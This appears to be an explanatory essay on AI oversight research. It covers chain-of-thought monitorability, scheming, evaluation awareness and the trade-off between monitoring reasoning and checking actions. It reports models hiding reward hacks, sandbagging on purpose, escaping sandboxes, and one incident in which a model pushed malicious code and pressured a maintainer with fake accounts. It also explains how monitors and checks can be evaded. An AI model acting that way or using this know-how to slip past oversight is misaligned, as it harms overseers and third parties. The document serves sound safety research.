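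Researchers need to know what drove an answer to tell whether the chain of thought omits something important. A common method is to give the model a hint and check whether its chain of thought mentions using the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) was an early study of such omissions.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score based on this method. The model answers a question several times, with and without the correct answer included as the user's guess. Suppose it is right in 20% of runs without the guess and 80% with it. The guess then accounts for at least

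(0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 75%

of the correct answers in the second group. Another model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the guess. If it does so in 45% of the correct runs, the score is 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%. The highest possible score is 100%. A low score means that the model often used the hint without saying so.

Such a score describes how a model behaves now. To judge how far a chain of thought could be trusted under pressure, researchers also measure two abilities. No-CoT capability is the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning. CoT controllability is the ability to control what the written reasoning contains, for example by leaving out a particular part.

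OpenAI linked the first ability to stronger base models and the second to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. A base model gets its strength from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers measure its success by perplexity. For a text of N tokens w₁, …, w_N, this is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely options each time. Lower is better, and the stronger base models in OpenAI's study are those with lower perplexity.

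The link with perplexity is a problem for developers because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. One likely explanation for the link is that much human writing gives results without the reasoning behind them, so a model that can do that reasoning internally will predict those results better. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. If the link holds, this part of monitorability declines as models get better at predicting text, so developers can't preserve it by avoiding a particular mistake.

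OpenAI concludes that the two abilities together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. It calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could do a task without writing out its reasoning may still tend to write it out.

### How much can a model do without writing?

AISI's measurements suggest that the first ability has grown very quickly. The increase from 6 minutes to 40 reflects difficulty for humans, not the time the model spent, and both figures are estimates, according to 凤凰网科技.

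A separate team reached a similar result with a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task, in human working time, at which GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. It puts this length between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test set, leaving few failures from which to estimate the limit. The study cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics, which is close to the 40 minutes in 凤凰网科技's account given how rough such estimates are.

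The same team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra seems to have made that gain within months. It improved most on sequential tasks, such as following a chain of lookups in which each result determines the next. Researchers had expected models to depend on written text as working memory for these tasks.

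Even the old limit of 6 minutes is more than enough for the office assistant's case, since few people would need 6 minutes of hard thought to decide to leave an awkward document out of a summary. The new limit matters more for work that used to require written reasoning, such as finding a subtle flaw in a program or planning several moves ahead.

### How well can a model control what it writes?

In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when it told them a monitor was reading. Larger models had more control than smaller ones, and all had less the longer they reasoned. This was reassuring, because a model that can't keep a subject out of its reasoning can't easily hide it from a monitor.

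That finding did not hold for every developer's models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for control did not exist yet. Weaker Gemini models also have more control than OpenAI's. Control therefore depends on who trained a model and how, as well as on its size, so results for one company's models may not apply to another's.

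AISI tested how well models can control their reasoning by asking them to leave specified content out of it. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The Stack reports that AISI's earlier review of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published with the model, also found that it had more control than its predecessors.

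A simple calculation shows why length matters. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of letting the forbidden subject slip in each thousand words it writes, and that the slips are independent. It gets through a thousand words without a slip 95% of the time, but through thirty thousand only

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

of the time. The 5% is invented and real slips are unlikely to be independent, but the direction is the same as in AISI's results. If training cut the chance of a slip to 1% per thousand words, the model would get through the same thirty thousand words 74% of the time, so a modest gain in control could remove much of the protection that length provides.

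AISI limits this finding to models explicitly instructed to leave something out, and has no figures on how often models do so in ordinary use. One of OpenAI's own tests, which 凤凰网科技 also describes, was a little closer to ordinary use. In it, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. Shorter reasoning gives a monitor less to examine, though it isn't necessarily less honest.

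### Architectures that reason without text

Some newer designs let a model carry on a long chain of reasoning internally, without writing results down and reading them back.

A looped model sends its internal results through the same layers several times before it produces each token. With L layers and T loops, its effective depth is L × T. The larger of two open models called Ouro has 48 layers and normally makes four loops, which gives it an effective depth of 192. Other designs go further and let a model do part of its reasoning in vectors, lists of numbers that never become words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists four threats to monitoring: a shift toward this kind of reasoning, a drift away from readable English, direct training pressure on the reasoning, and indirect effects of training.

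Press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model made the question pressing. Wang and Balappanawar's team therefore tested whether loops make reasoning less revealing. They varied the number of loops in the Ouro models and left everything else the same, which separates the effect of looping from differences in training. The table shows the smaller model's scores under the hint method described above, for the three tasks where the score clearly fell. In these runs, the researchers asked the model not to reveal the hint.

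| Task | Score with 4 loops (%) | Score with 8 loops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 |

The other five tasks showed little change. The model solved about as many problems with eight loops as with four, and changes in its success rate did not track changes in its score, so the drop does not seem to come from the model doing worse on the problems. In some runs with more loops, the model treated the hint as a way to check an answer it had reached independently, or did not mention it at all.

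The researchers also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were less monitorable overall. This comparison is noisier because the models also differ in training data and style. Together, the two results suggest that extra loops can make a given model less monitorable on some tasks, but the architecture alone doesn't determine how monitorable a model is. All of these models are tiny compared with GPT-6 Astra, and only the Ouro family allowed the controlled test, so the results can't show how much of Astra's decline comes from its design. Greater general ability would produce the same decline, since a more capable model makes fewer errors it has to work through in writing.

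### A penalty that taught silence

A model may also omit something because training has rewarded the omission. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental case at Google. During a training run, a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

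If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The model still acknowledged most of its hacks, so most of the 61% drop in hacking vocabulary apparently came from its describing them in fewer or milder words. A developer who judged progress by how often hacking came up in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

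Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and there talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed such talk in the first run, although both runs were small and neither produced a model that Google released. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway, since models often find more loopholes as training goes on.

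The incentive is easy to work out. Suppose honest work earns a reward r, a hack adds a gain g, and the trainer subtracts λ whenever the reasoning mentions a hack. The model can then earn:

- r for honest work
- r + g − λ for a hack that it mentions
- r + g for a hack that it does not mention

A large penalty λ makes honest work earn more reward than an open hack, but the silent hack still earns the most however large λ is.

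The same argument applies against training a model on a monitor's verdicts. If a monitor reads the reasoning and its alarms reduce the reward, the alarms act as the penalty λ. Improving the monitor doesn't help if it still depends on what the model writes, because even detecting every mention of a hack doesn't change the reward for a silent one. Suppose the monitor also examines the solution and catches a silent hack with probability d. The silent hack then earns r + g − λd on average, and honest work earns more only if λd > g. The penalty can therefore work if the check on the result is reliable, but if the check is weak, training mostly selects for hacks that it misses.

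Training a model on the monitor's verdicts also makes those verdicts less reliable as evidence. A clean chain of thought gives some reason to think that the model did nothing wrong, but after such training it may show only that the model has learned what the monitor reacts to. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

A developer can still act on an alarm. A harness can block the step without changing the model. During training, a developer can read the flagged reasoning, find the loophole in the test and close it. That reduces g to zero, so the hack no longer earns extra reward, whether or not the model mentions it.

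Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. According to earlier reports, monitorability improves by itself at the start of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that this improvement depends strongly on the training data, especially on how varied it is. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google acknowledges Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models. A company can have a policy against penalizing reasoning and still release a model that is harder to monitor.

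### Do monitors still help with long and difficult tasks?

The best reply to these findings is that they concern what models can do with little written reasoning, while the most serious plans may need a lot of it. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reports no sign that the model encodes hidden reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and suggests the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI's findings come mainly from tests in which it told the model to avoid the monitor. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

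AISI also still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. There is some evidence from real use that models don't hide everything they could. OpenAI has reported cases in which its agents tried to interfere with the oversight of their work, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the written reasoning remained transparent in those cases.

But an agent can plan harm only briefly during a long task. If the office assistant writes thousands of words about hundreds of files and then misleads the team about one of them, the length of its reasoning doesn't make that decision easier to find. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, as it is with the misleading summary.

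AISI found that recent models are also better than earlier ones at avoiding detection by monitors that see only actions, so a developer can't simply rely on actions instead.

Taylor and colleagues report that some of the properties on which monitoring depends are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated when it warned of the problem in May. AISI sees no sign that this trend will reverse by itself, and expects that monitors may be able to reliably detect fewer kinds of misbehavior from actions or written reasoning alone. The practical effect is less clear, because AISI's tests measure what models can do under particular conditions. A rise in that ability could have little effect on ordinary work for some time, though it would matter much sooner if a model had a reason of its own to stay silent.

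## What changes if the model is scheming?

A scheming model has a reason of its own to keep things out of its reasoning. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, quote the usual definition of scheming, "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", and split it into several claims. Taken together, the claims suggest a strict definition. An agent is scheming if:

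- it pursues a goal that its overseers do not share
- it does so without anyone's instruction
- it hides the goal, or what it does to reach it, from its overseers because hiding helps

The table applies this definition to behavior that people can easily confuse with scheming.

| Behavior | Whose goal is the agent pursuing? | Does it hide this from its overseers? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The user's | No |
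| Overreach | The user's | Usually not |
| Gaming a grader | A high score, which training rewarded | Sometimes |
| Following an injected instruction | An attacker's | Only if the instruction calls for it |
| Scheming | Its own | Yes |

A goal is the agent's "own" here if neither a user nor an attacker supplied it. Such a goal probably came from training. Gaming a grader is the hardest behavior to separate from scheming. A model that exploits a faulty test is scheming if it disguises the exploit so that developers won't repair the test, but not if it leaves the exploit in plain view. The Google model that stopped mentioning its hacks is a borderline case. It left out something its developers wanted to know, but because training had rewarded the omission, we can't conclude that the model planned to deceive them.

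An agent can deceive someone or knowingly break a rule without scheming. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The model deceived a stranger to pursue the goal AISI had set, so on this evidence the case is overreach rather than scheming. Anthropic's system card for the model, *Claude Fable 5*, adds that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions for a user's goals while its internal activity indicates that it knows they are transgressive.

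### The argument for checking actions

The case for relying on action checks against a schemer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A schemer can influence the evidence about its intent.
2. A sound check at the action boundary does not depend on that evidence.
3. Therefore, the check's guarantee survives scheming.

Scheming does not change the verdict of a check that is independent of the agent's reasoning. In *Faramesh*, the verdict depends on the action, the policy and the state of the system, so an honest agent and a scheming agent that propose the same call will get the same answer. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning cannot guarantee this, because a scheming agent can influence the evidence the monitor uses. AISI (2026) drew the same practical lesson from the July incident, concluding that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

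A scheming model can influence some evidence more than other evidence. It writes its own chain of thought, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes chain of thought as a weakening source of insight into the leading models. It does not control the employee's request, but it may have written some of the documents it reads later. It does not select its internal activity the way it selects words, but training shapes both. A probe trained on known examples of deception may also miss an unfamiliar kind.

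The claim that a check is independent of this evidence depends heavily on the check being sound. A check relies on a record of the system's state, and the agent may be able to change that record. For example, a rule might let the assistant delete a file only if another copy exists. A schemer could save an altered version under the same name, and a check that compared only names would approve deleting the original. To be sound, the check has to compare the contents or use records the agent cannot write to. A language model reviewer isn't sound either, because a schemer can look for actions that the reviewer will misjudge.

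Even without scheming, the protection also fails if the boundary doesn't exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

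Even a sound check guarantees only that the agent won't do what the policy forbids, and a schemer can look for harm that the policy permits. Suppose an agent could do harm in 1,000 ways and the policy blocks 990 of them. A confused agent that stumbles into one at random gets through 1% of the time. A schemer that knows the policy chooses from the other ten and gets through every time. If h(a) is the harm done by an action a, and the policy permits the set of actions Q, then the most harm any agent can do in one step is

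max h(a), for a in Q.

For a whole task, the same formula applies to permitted sequences of actions. The policy therefore limits the damage the agent can do, whatever the agent wants. This is valuable when the limit is low, as with an agent that can issue only a few small refunds. It is much less reassuring for an agent that does safety research at an AI company, where a subtly biased experiment could do serious harm through ordinary edits and reports. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) test for this kind of sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by placing models in a simulated laboratory as research assistants.

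### The argument for inspecting intent

Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to rewrite the script that backs up the archive, and the new script skips one folder. The assistant may have slipped or may have wanted the folder to disappear. The argument for inspecting intent starts from cases like this:

1. A planted flaw and an honest one can be identical in both the tool call and its effects.
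2. The difference between them is the agent's purpose.
3. Therefore, only evidence of purpose can distinguish them.

A company can find the flaw without knowing whether the assistant intended it, because trying to restore the archive from the backup will reveal the missing folder either way. But intent affects what the company should do next. It can correct the script after an honest mistake, but after sabotage it has to suspect everything else the assistant wrote and expect another attempt.

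Evidence of purpose can also come from a pattern of actions. Suppose honest flaws are equally likely to affect any of ten folders. The chance that four independent flaws would all affect the folder of audit records is 1 in 10,000, so that pattern would suggest a purpose even if the assistant's reasoning showed no sign of one. Similarly, Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that criminal law ordinarily infers intent from conduct and context because nobody can observe it directly. But a pattern takes several harmful acts to emerge, and a scheming model may need only one.

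To catch a single planted flaw, a monitor must find the agent's purpose in its reasoning or internal activity, where concealment does the most damage. Suppose one agent in a hundred is a schemer and honest agents never write anything incriminating. If the monitor catches 90% of schemers, a clean record lowers the chance that an agent is a schemer from 1% to about 0.1%. If schemers hide their purpose well and the monitor catches only 5%, a clean record lowers that chance only to about 0.95%. An alarm would be equally strong evidence in both cases, so concealment mainly makes a clean record less informative.

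Models have sometimes left their purposes visible. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. It was also significantly more likely to give outputs that were misleading compared with its chain of thought, a mismatch an evaluator could see only by reading the reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to behave this way.

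A model's written reasoning can also be wrong even when the model isn't scheming. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. A monitor that trusted this reasoning would conclude that the agent believed the people it was attacking weren't real. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers and warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

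### What tests for scheming have found

Claims about scheming combine capability (whether a model can scheme) and propensity (whether it tends to). Experiments need to measure the two separately.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran the best-known early experiments on scheming in December 2024. In one of them, as Summerfield and colleagues describe it, researchers told a model to pursue a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, "at all costs". The model then found information suggesting that its developers wanted something else, and it had an opportunity to take an unethical step, such as disabling an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes took that step. In another experiment, a model with the goal of advancing mathematics learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of a set of questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without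 that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

Apollo concluded that five models, including OpenAI's o1 and others from Anthropic, Google and Meta, were capable of scheming within a task. This is good evidence that the models can scheme but weaker evidence that they tend to, because the prompt gave them their goals and its wording pushed them to put those goals first.

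In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to act covertly. In their tests, the trained models took covert actions much less often, but still took some. The models also recognized tests more often, so they may have behaved better partly because they knew they were being tested.

By 2026, developers regularly reported tests of misbehavior in the system cards they published with new models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Anthropic's tests of its November model in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

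These figures measure overreach. A model that uses a stray credential may only be trying to finish its task, and the rate does not show why it used the credential or whether it tried to hide doing so. A low rate is also weak evidence of what the model could do if it tried. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The model was less inclined to leave a sandbox than earlier models and refused in 64% of runs, but 凤凰网科技 reports that 45% of the escapes it did attempt from the weakest simulated sandbox succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

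### How evaluation awareness weakens the results

Apollo Research (2026) warns that an AI system capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could look harmless in tests and behave differently after release. Apollo had already encountered evaluation awareness when testing Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model remarked so often on the possibility of being in a test that Apollo did not think the results provided much evidence about its alignment.

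Developers and evaluators publish rates of evaluation awareness that measure different things. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-deployment tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. That figure covers only one test, and it does not show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated or how often the thought changed its behavior.

Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, and it measures something closer to an effect on behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator reviews each test transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts at that level was 36% for Opus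 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A rough calculation shows why that matters. Let q be the share of runs in which awareness improves the model's behavior, and suppose that it never misbehaves in those runs. If the overall rate of misbehavior is r, the rate in the remaining runs is

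r / (1 − q).

With the sandbox result of 3.1% for r, a q of 43% gives 5.4%, while a q of 96% gives 77.5%. Neither figure is an estimate of how Mythos 5.2 behaves in real use, because the values of q come from other tests and considering whether a situation is a test may not improve behavior. But the same reassuring result is compatible with very different behavior outside tests, depending on q, which nobody has measured for the sandbox scenarios.

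Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, since an agent may attack more freely if it believes its victims are fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior in a suspected test deserves less weight, because an honest model and a schemer would both behave well. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

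A model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Mythos model whose internal activity showed it recognizing tests and adjusting its behavior, with no trace of either in its reasoning. For this reason, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals. Evaluators can then use steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs. If the model starts to misbehave when they suppress the signal associated with being in a test, its earlier good behavior depended on that signal. Evaluators have already tried steering on Mythos Preview.

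Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in security tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that "low" is still right for Mythos 5.2.

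Evaluation awareness affects estimates of how often an agent will attempt harm, but it doesn't affect a test like Fokou's, which sends harmful tool calls to the boundary with no model involved. A developer can use such a test to learn what a fixed check blocks, but not which harms a scheming model would find that the check allows.

### Are researchers seeing intentions that aren't there?

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, argue that research on scheming repeats the errors of the 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Those attempts relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace analyzed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

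A famous anecdote about GPT-4 has similar weaknesses. The model supposedly tried to hire and deceive a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to get past a test meant to block bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as real cheating, but the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad ones.

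They also object that many experiments lack a suitable comparison. A model that gives wrong answers after being told to may only be following instructions. A model that wavers between finishing its work and obeying an order to shut down might waver in the same way between two desserts if its instructions conflicted, though the shutdown case sounds menacing. They compare a language model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster reveals little about how the actor behaves offstage. They also criticize claims about evaluation awareness, because a model that can tell test transcripts from real ones does not necessarily recognize its own situation.

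These objections are strongest against the 2024 experiments, where the prompt supplied both the goal and the pressure. They are weaker against the July incident, because nobody wrote a scenario to tempt Mythos 5 into attacking a stranger, the failures were counted out of 43 runs, and AISI followed up with controlled reruns. But it is not clear that the incident involved scheming. The best-documented harms are cases of overreach, while much of the evidence for scheming comes from scenarios that researchers built to bring it out. Summerfield and colleagues want stronger experiments because they take the risk seriously.

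### A working test of intention

One such experiment would ask whether the agent acts differently when the act no longer serves the supposed goal. For an act a and a goal g, researchers can measure

Δ = P(a | a serves g) − P(a | a does not serve g),

while keeping everything else as similar as possible. A Δ near zero suggests that the agent was not doing a for the sake of g. A large Δ suggests that it was.

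Suppose the office assistant's summary omits a log showing who deleted an important file. In one version of the task, the log shows that the assistant deleted it, and in the other, that a colleague did. If the assistant omits the log in 18 of 20 runs of the first version and 2 of 20 of the second, Δ is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and the omission looks like an attempt to hide its own error. If it omits the log 18 times in each version, it is probably just bad at summaries. To establish scheming, researchers would also have to rule out that a user or an attacker supplied the goal, and show that the assistant hides the log because its overseers read the summary.

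Järviniemi and colleagues' results allow a similar check on Mythos 5's stated reason for attacking, that it believed its targets were simulated. If that were the only reason, it should not have attacked when it recognized that the targets were real. Yet it frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The belief in a simulation therefore does not fully explain the attacks. The check is imperfect because a model's answer to a direct question may differ from what guided it during the task.

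The test has limits. Researchers have to guess the goal before they can vary it, and an agent that recognizes the experiment may behave well in both versions. An agent playing the part of a saboteur would test positive, and so would a thermostat, which stops heating when more heat would no longer help it reach its set temperature. A positive result therefore shows only that the act depends on the goal, not that the agent has beliefs, a stable character or any experience.

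A defense doesn't need to settle whether an agent "really" wants its goal or is playing a role. A check on actions can enforce its policy without any concept of intention. A monitor needs the concept to predict what the agent will do next. An agent that made a mistake may stop once someone corrects it, while an agent pursuing a goal may look for another route when a check blocks the first. That prediction is the same if the agent is playing a role, and a role-playing agent with real tools can delete the same files.

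## Which approach has caught more in tests and real incidents?

In tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning have usually caught more than monitors that see only its actions. In most well-documented real incidents from 2025 and 2026, however, a narrower permission would have prevented the harm, and in none of them did a warning in the agent's reasoning reach anyone in time. The two kinds of evidence are hard to combine because the tests leave out enforced permissions and the incident record includes only failures that somebody noticed.

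### Three views of the same behavior

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI recorded what a model did on programming tasks and showed different parts of the record to different monitors. They reported that a monitor that could read the model's chain of thought caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, extends the comparison to 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three types:

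- In an intervention test, researchers change one thing in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether that change explains the model's behavior.
- In a process test, a problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

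Some tasks were ordinary questions about mathematics, physics or health. Others gave the model a chance to flatter the user, show racial or gender bias, or cheat on a coding task that it could not complete honestly. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking. For comparison, OpenAI added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, whose full reasoning outsiders can read. One monitor received only the chain of thought, another received only the actions and final answer, and a third received everything.

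In almost every setting, the monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than the one that saw only actions and answers. Extra thinking time also improved a monitor's results faster if it could read the reasoning. The main exception was Scruples, a test of flattery, where the models' reasoning revealed very little.

The tasks create part of this gap. In an intervention test, the monitor has to determine why a model gave an answer, and in a process test, how the model reached it, so a monitor that sees only the answer has little evidence. The outcome-property tests are fairer, because when a program cheats on its tests, the cheating is usually visible in the code. A company that only wants to stop a harmful action may not need to know the reason for it.

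OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything suspicious. The new reasoning that a question prompted was more useful to the monitor than the model's reply. This suggests that a model's reasoning reveals more than what it tells the user, although OpenAI calls the result preliminary.

### How the score works

OpenAI needed a score that a monitor could not raise by flagging everything, so it used g-mean². The simplest form, which Xiong and colleagues use, multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores zero.

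Intervention tests need a longer formula because nobody can tell whether the hint caused any particular answer. In the earlier example, taken as 100 runs with the hint and 100 without, the hint accounts for at least 60 of the 80 hinted answers, or 75%, so a good monitor should flag at least that share. The formula, which *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out in full, is

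g-mean² = min(1, s / q) × √(n₀ × n₁).

Here q is the 75%, and s is the share of the 80 hinted answers that the monitor flags. The other two terms measure how well the monitor avoids false alarms: n₀ is the share of unhinted runs that it does not flag, and n₁ is the same share for runs in which the model saw the hint but gave a different answer. The table shows worked examples for three invented monitors.

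| | Reads the reasoning | Sees only the answer | Flags half of all runs at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 80 hinted answers | 54 | 12 | 40 |
| s / q | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Left alone, of 100 runs without the hint | 95 | 90 | 50 |
| Left alone, of 20 other runs with the hint | 17 | 18 | 10 |
| g-mean² | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The random monitor has no information, yet it scores higher than the monitor that is given only the answer. A low score can therefore mean that a monitor rarely raises alarms, and a monitor can score 0.33 by guessing at random.

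The first factor may also overstate how much the monitor catches. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes it as an upper limit on the share of hint-driven answers caught. In the example, the 54 alarms might include all 20 answers that the model would have given anyway. The monitor would then have caught only 34 of the 60 answers that the hint caused, or 57% instead of 90%.

The score becomes unreliable when the hint has little effect. If q is only 10%, a monitor that flags one run in ten at random scores 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in OpenAI's first results. The researchers had also scored the monitor on cases where the hint had no effect but seemed to have one by chance.

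They fix this by splitting the samples. Each question has 30 runs with the hint and 30 without. They use 18 of each to decide whether the hint has a clear effect, and compute the score on the other 12 of each. Using the same runs for both steps would favor questions on which the effect happened to look large. On a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, the original score had fallen late in a training run, a worrying sign that the model might be getting better at hiding what it did. After the correction, too few questions showed a clear effect for the researchers to report a score. The original score had apparently fallen because there was no longer any sandbagging for the monitor to find.

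Guan and colleagues also released most of the datasets and the scoring code so other developers can report the same measure. Their example results for GPT-5.4 use only a monitor that reads the reasoning, so they don't repeat the comparison with monitoring actions.

### Later comparisons

Later studies mostly agree with OpenAI that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026), on how a model's values silently shape its answers, found much lower scores for every model when the monitor saw only the response to the user. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that reading the reasoning helped when an agent revealed a hidden task in its reasoning but not in its tool calls.

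Wang and colleagues used all three views in their study of looped models, on eight tasks from MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark. On the logic, science and engineering tasks, extra loops made the reasoning less revealing. The monitor that saw everything also scored lower with extra loops on these tasks, so seeing the actions did not make up for what the reasoning left out.

How well a monitor of a model's reasoning works depends on what it has to detect. A model can easily mention a hint in its prompt because the hint is already in words. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared influences that the model was told to act on with influences that nobody pointed out to it. Monitors detected the first kind more often, by 46, 11 and 42 percentage points in three settings. Tests built on explicit hints may therefore overstate how often a monitor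 would notice a bias that the model never puts into words.

Unprompted cheating is also hard to find in a model's reasoning. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks without being prompted. The models often didn't write any reasoning about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the actions where it cheated. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI found the cheating with a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions. Because the monitor may miss cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

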